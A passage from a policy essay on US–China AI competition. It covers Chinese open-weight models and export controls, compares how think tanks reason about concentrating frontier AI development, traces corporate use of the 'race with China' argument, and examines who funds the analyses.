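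The schedule could differ by ability. Kimi K3's results suggest that China is much further behind in cyberattacks than in building websites, so evaluators could hold back models that are good at cyberattacks for longer. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warns that the cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That misuse could come from criminals and other countries as well as China.

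An American open-weight model could attract users without being the best. If, for example, a closed model passes 80% of coding tasks and an open one passes 60% at a tenth of the cost per attempt, each task the open model passes costs about 13% as much as one the closed model passes. The open model is then a good bargain for customers who can easily check its results, but a poor one where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice. A company that rents out computing capacity, such as Amazon, might profit from giving a model away if customers paid to run it on the company's servers.

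### Will China close its best models?

American open models would face less competition if China stopped releasing its own. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute writes in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026) that the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. He had written in July that China had caught up at the frontier, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. The two claims are consistent, because a government has more reason to guard a model once it is among the best in the world. The Center for a New American Security (2026) also expects Beijing to find it harder to reconcile openness with security as Chinese models approach the frontier.

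Beijing has taken some steps toward restricting foreign access to Chinese AI. In July, Chinese officials discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October, the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exporting core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports an exception for customers who only send requests to a model.

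Technology that developers have already made public would also be exempt, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). This exemption would protect older open models but leaves some doubt about new ones, whose weights aren't public before release.

So far the doubt hasn't stopped anyone. A week after the draft appeared, Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, and by December EconoTimes was ranking it among open-weight models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing wants to show that it can shut off the supply, without doing so now. In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is cited as believing that open models are too politically useful for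 the Communist Party to drop.

Chinese companies seem most likely to keep their best models to themselves and publish slightly weaker ones. Foreign companies would still have cheap Chinese models, so Beijing would lose little influence abroad, but American officials would find it harder to tell how far behind China was. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 on chips of its choosing because the weights were public. It tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited CAISI to a selection of cyber tests.

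## How much the think-tank analyses can show

CAISI's estimate of how far China lags comes from tests that others could repeat. Claims about concentration are harder to check, because no country has merged five frontier developers or broken up a company that owns one. People who make these claims have to rely on indirect support, such as economic theory, past cases, chip counts or insiders' opinions.

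| Body or author | Method | Conclusion | Weakest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITIF | Economic argument | Don't break up the largest firms | Treats a loss to these firms as a loss to the country |
| Ellis and Frederick, Heritage Foundation | Economic argument and legal analysis | Two antitrust bills wouldn't harm national security | The start-ups they praise mostly don't train frontier models |
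| Thierer, R Street Institute | Economic argument and historical analogy | Keep the government from controlling AI companies | The airline board he cites never owned an airline |
| Foster and Arnold, CSET | List of open questions | None, since the effects depend on the break-up | Doesn't weigh the effects against each other |
| Gertz and Kilcrease, CNAS | Expert interviews and possible futures | Change what is profitable for developers | Readers can't check confidential interviews |
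| Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought | Reasoning through each consideration | One project would probably be worse | How much weight concentrated power deserves |
| Berg and Ho, Epoch AI | Measured data, extended into the future | A national project could train a model two years ahead of the trend | Assumes the government can gather the chips and power |
| Aschenbrenner | Historical analogy and trends | A national project is necessary and likely | A lead in models has to become a lead in weapons |
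| Gladstone AI | Expert interviews | China has almost certainly penetrated the laboratories | The most alarming evidence comes from unnamed insiders |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Scenario | A race could lead China to centralize and steal American weights | Needs a long chain of events |

### What each method can establish

An economic argument can show the expected direction of an effect but rarely its size. ITIF reasons that large firms can afford riskier research, while Ellis and Frederick reason that a dominant firm has less to gain from it. Both effects could occur in the same company. Ellis and Frederick cite a telephone answering machine that a Bell Labs engineer built in the 1930s. AT&T's managers suppressed it for more than 20 years because they feared people would make fewer calls. But the same laboratory invented the transistor, so the example can't show which effect was larger.

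A historical case shows that something is possible. The Army built secret cities in under two years, and a court oversaw the break-up of a company with a million employees. But one case is little evidence of how often such efforts succeed, especially when the writer chose it. Aschenbrenner picked the Manhattan Project, Chessen and Martell picked Apollo, and Thierer picked an airline regulator that failed. A fairer test would start from a list of large government technology programs, including forgotten ones.

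Measurement works well for things that already exist. Epoch AI can count chips, and anyone who doubts the count can redo it from sales and power figures. Berg and Ho's estimate now looks too low for both chips and power, but it was precise enough for later data to correct it, unlike most of these analyses. However, the most important number in the pooling example was how much a merger would slow the improvement of methods, and nobody can measure that before a merger happens.

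Interviews are useful for finding out what goes on inside secretive companies, but much less so for predicting the effects of a merger that none of the interviewees has lived through. Their findings also depend on who agrees to talk. RAND's 32 experts disagreed about whether any security measures could stop the most capable states, so a different selection might have produced a different balance of opinion.

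A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, and it may reveal a step that others had missed. But each added step makes the whole story less likely, which is easy to forget because detail makes a story feel more believable. For example, jhallard's story about a seized laboratory has five steps. If each had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

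Legal analysis often answers a narrower question more firmly. Ellis and Frederick could answer one claim about the antitrust bills by reading their text. But when the government uses an old law in a new way, lawyers have to predict how judges will rule. The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic rested on different laws, and so far only one has survived in court. Even a correct reading of the Defense Production Act would show only that the President may take control of chips, not that doing so would help.

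Hadshar and Davidson's approach probably suits the question best. They list what might change and say what each change depends on, so a reader who disagrees can see exactly where. But their conclusion is a tentative guess, which is hard to use in a congressional hearing.

### From "it depends" to "it will"

The argument over antitrust and the Pentagon shows how an analysis's caveats get dropped. In 2020, Foster and Arnold asked how breaking up large technology companies would affect the Pentagon, and wrote that their goal was "not to answer these questions" but to set them out for further research.

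In September 2021, 12 former national-security officials signed a letter warning against antitrust bills. All 12 had ties to the large technology companies, according to a Politico report that Ellis and Frederick cite. In Ellis and Frederick's account of the lobbying, dozens of former officials were arguing by 2022 that any antitrust reform would harm the United States in its competition with China. The companies' side predicted that the bills would "result in major cyber threats".

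Ellis and Frederick leave out Foster and Arnold's uncertainty and discuss a different policy. Foster and Arnold asked about break-ups, but neither of the two bills that Ellis and Frederick discuss would have broken up a company. One of the bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, expressly excluded entities under the control of the Chinese government from its protections. It also didn't require companies to share data with anyone the government considered a security risk. Ellis and Frederick's warning depends on hostile companies gaining access, so it should at least have mentioned these exceptions.

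There is no evidence that the former officials took their argument from Foster and Arnold, so the comparison shows how two groups treated a similar question, not that the officials distorted a source. Ellis and Frederick also had a strong motive to describe the letters unfavorably. They drop conditions too, since their economic theory covers only a dominant firm's incentives, but they promise in their summary that competition "will produce the innovation that America needs."

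### How companies sold the race

This kind of lobbying is older than the dispute over frontier AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces it to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

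In 2018, while testifying to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He was then the head of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

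Companies then used the argument against regulation in general. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

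Companies also use the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and thinks the United States wins by sharing its technology. If people can use the race to argue for both policies, it isn't enough to justify either one.

Transformer also questions whether China is in this race. The Chinese government's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI, its latest five-year plan mentions it only cautiously, and Beijing hasn't tried to centralize the country's compute. But CSET (2026) says its researchers have shown that China is "aggressively pursuing" AGI through a wider range of methods than American companies use. Both could be right, because China could support a lot of research on AGI without a crash program to get there first. Only a crash program would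 make an American merger urgent.

Glickman, Kak and Myers West object to the argument's effect on domestic debate. Kak and Myers West run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large AI companies. Once people accept the logic of an arms race, they write, any limit on corporate power looks "plainly unpatriotic", like trying to block the Apollo program. They add that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a nation more competitive, a modest claim that is consistent with American inventors' gains after the AT&T break-up. But an argument can be convenient for companies and still be true, and Chinese models are in fact only months behind.

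In 2025, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* accused Washington think tanks of being "uncritical supporters" of the government's chip controls, and complained that nobody had brought in enough people who understood China or the chip industry. The criticism is too sweeping for 2026, when Kahl, Chan and Rhodium Group have all questioned the idea of a single race. It is fairer about the years when officials designed the controls, since several of those officials had worked at CSET.

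### Who pays for the analysis

*Big Ideas and Big Money* rates nine of the top 50 American think tanks as fully transparent about their funding and 23 as partly transparent, while the other 18 don't reveal their donors. Several organizations in this debate name donors, including ITIF in *Our Supporters*, CSET in *Funding Policy*, Epoch AI in *Funders*, and CNAS in a list it publishes every year. The Heritage Foundation's *Financial Information* gives the corporate share of the foundation's income and says the foundation names donors who agree to be named. R Street Institute's *About R Street* refers readers to tax filings.

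| Body | Largest known sources of support | Links to technology companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ITIF | Companies and foundations, with no amounts | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX each gave over $10,000 |
| Heritage Foundation | More than 500,000 members | All companies together give under 2% of contributions |
| R Street Institute | Foundations, led by Hewlett | Google contributes, amount unknown |
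| CSET | Open Philanthropy, over $10 million | Google.org gave $1 million to $10 million; Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI gave less |
| CNAS | Amazon, Coefficient Giving, Northrop Grumman and a Pentagon office, at least $500,000 each | Google and Meta gave $100,000 to $250,000 each; Microsoft and Nvidia gave $50,000 to $100,000 each |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, about $48 million since 2022 | Paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, plus some AI stocks |

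ITIF cites the research budgets of five companies to argue against break-ups, and all five are ITIF donors. Its donors also include four of the five frontier developers or their parent companies, all except OpenAI. ITIF doesn't publish the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on these donors.

R Street is harder to assess. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, which collects tax filings, lists $28.3 million in grants to the group between 2018 and 2025, including $7.1 million from the Hewlett Foundation. But R Street took in $15.1 million in 2024 alone, according to ProPublica, so much of its money probably came from sources missing from these grant records. One is Google, whose *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists R Street among the groups that receive the most from the company's American policy team, along with ITIF, Brookings, Carnegie, CSIS, the American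 Enterprise Institute and the Cato Institute.

Like Google, Coefficient Giving funds many of the organizations in this debate. The foundation, called Open Philanthropy until recently, is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and focuses on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. It launched CSET with $55 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, and a later agreement raised CSET's total funding above $100 million. It has also funded RAND and provides about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. If CSET, RAND and Epoch AI agree that advanced AI is strategically important, that is weaker confirmation than agreement among three organizations with unrelated funders.

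Aschenbrenner would also profit personally from the build-out he recommends. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. In January 2025 he gave Epoch AI $200,000 for a benchmark, six months before Berg and Ho published their estimate of a national project. Berg and Ho's errors don't obviously favor his interests. They underestimated the available chips, which made the project look smaller, and the power it would need, which made it look easier.

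### Why the donor list doesn't settle it

A donor may fund an institute because they already agree. In that case the money may not change anyone's opinion, but it pays for more papers on one side. It can also influence which questions researchers don't study, and that is hard to see from outside.

ITIF claims that smaller firms struggle to fund breakthroughs, but it makes an exception, citing D-Wave, a quantum computing company that is also an ITIF donor. D-Wave is a sensible example despite the apparent conflict of interest, because it does build quantum computers. Readers can test the exception by examining D-Wave's machines.

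Funding is more useful for deciding which claims to check first than for judging whether they are true. ITIF's corporate donors benefit if readers assume that whatever hurts those companies also hurts the country, so that assumption deserves the closest look. The patent evidence from the AT&T break-up gives it only mixed support.

Refusing a company's money doesn't make an institute neutral. In October 2020 the Heritage Foundation turned down $225,000 from Google. Its president, Kay Coles James, mainly complained about censorship of conservatives, but also explained that Heritage was reviewing antitrust proposals and didn't want anyone to think Google had influenced its conclusions (James 2020). Axios' *Heritage Foundation turned down six-figure tech donations* (2021) reports that Heritage also returned $150,000 to Facebook. The sacrifice was small, since Google's offer equaled about a quarter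 of 1% of what Heritage had raised in 2019. So when Ellis and Frederick attacked the companies two years later, Heritage wasn't relying on their money, and members who resented the platforms may even have welcomed the attack.

### Findings that donors wouldn't like

CNAS offers a better test. *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (Responsible Statecraft, 2021) asked whether the think tank's reports directly promoted its donors' interests. Yet Gertz and Kilcrease want the government to make AI companies legally responsible for harm and to keep most advanced compute in the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have all given money to CNAS, and these policies would reduce sales or raise costs for at least some of them. But Coefficient Giving also funds CNAS and would probably like both ideas. The donors' interests differ so much that almost any conclusion will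 please one of them and disappoint another.

CSET's research on Chinese military purchases of AI informed congressional oversight of chip exports, which must have displeased Nvidia. But Nvidia gave CSET less than $15,000 in 2025, so CSET was risking very little funding. Corrigan's support for a more competitive AI market is a stronger example of CSET risking a donor's support, because Google.org gave it over $1 million that year. Even so, Google could accept many kinds of competition policy.

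Transformer is perhaps the clearest case. Its history of the race argument lists Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and it discloses the funding.

None of these think tanks seems to have clearly reversed its position on concentration because of new evidence. CSET moved from open questions in 2020 to support for competition in 2025, but different people wrote the two papers. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project in 2024 later published a study of China's very different approach, but didn't withdraw its proposal. The Pentagon, which is not a think tank, came to regret the defense mergers it had encouraged.

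Dario Amodei has changed his emphasis more than once. In 2017 he warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review. By 2025 he firmly supported winning it, and in 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down. Support for winning the race suited his company, which was raising money to build frontier models, while slowing down could reduce its lead.
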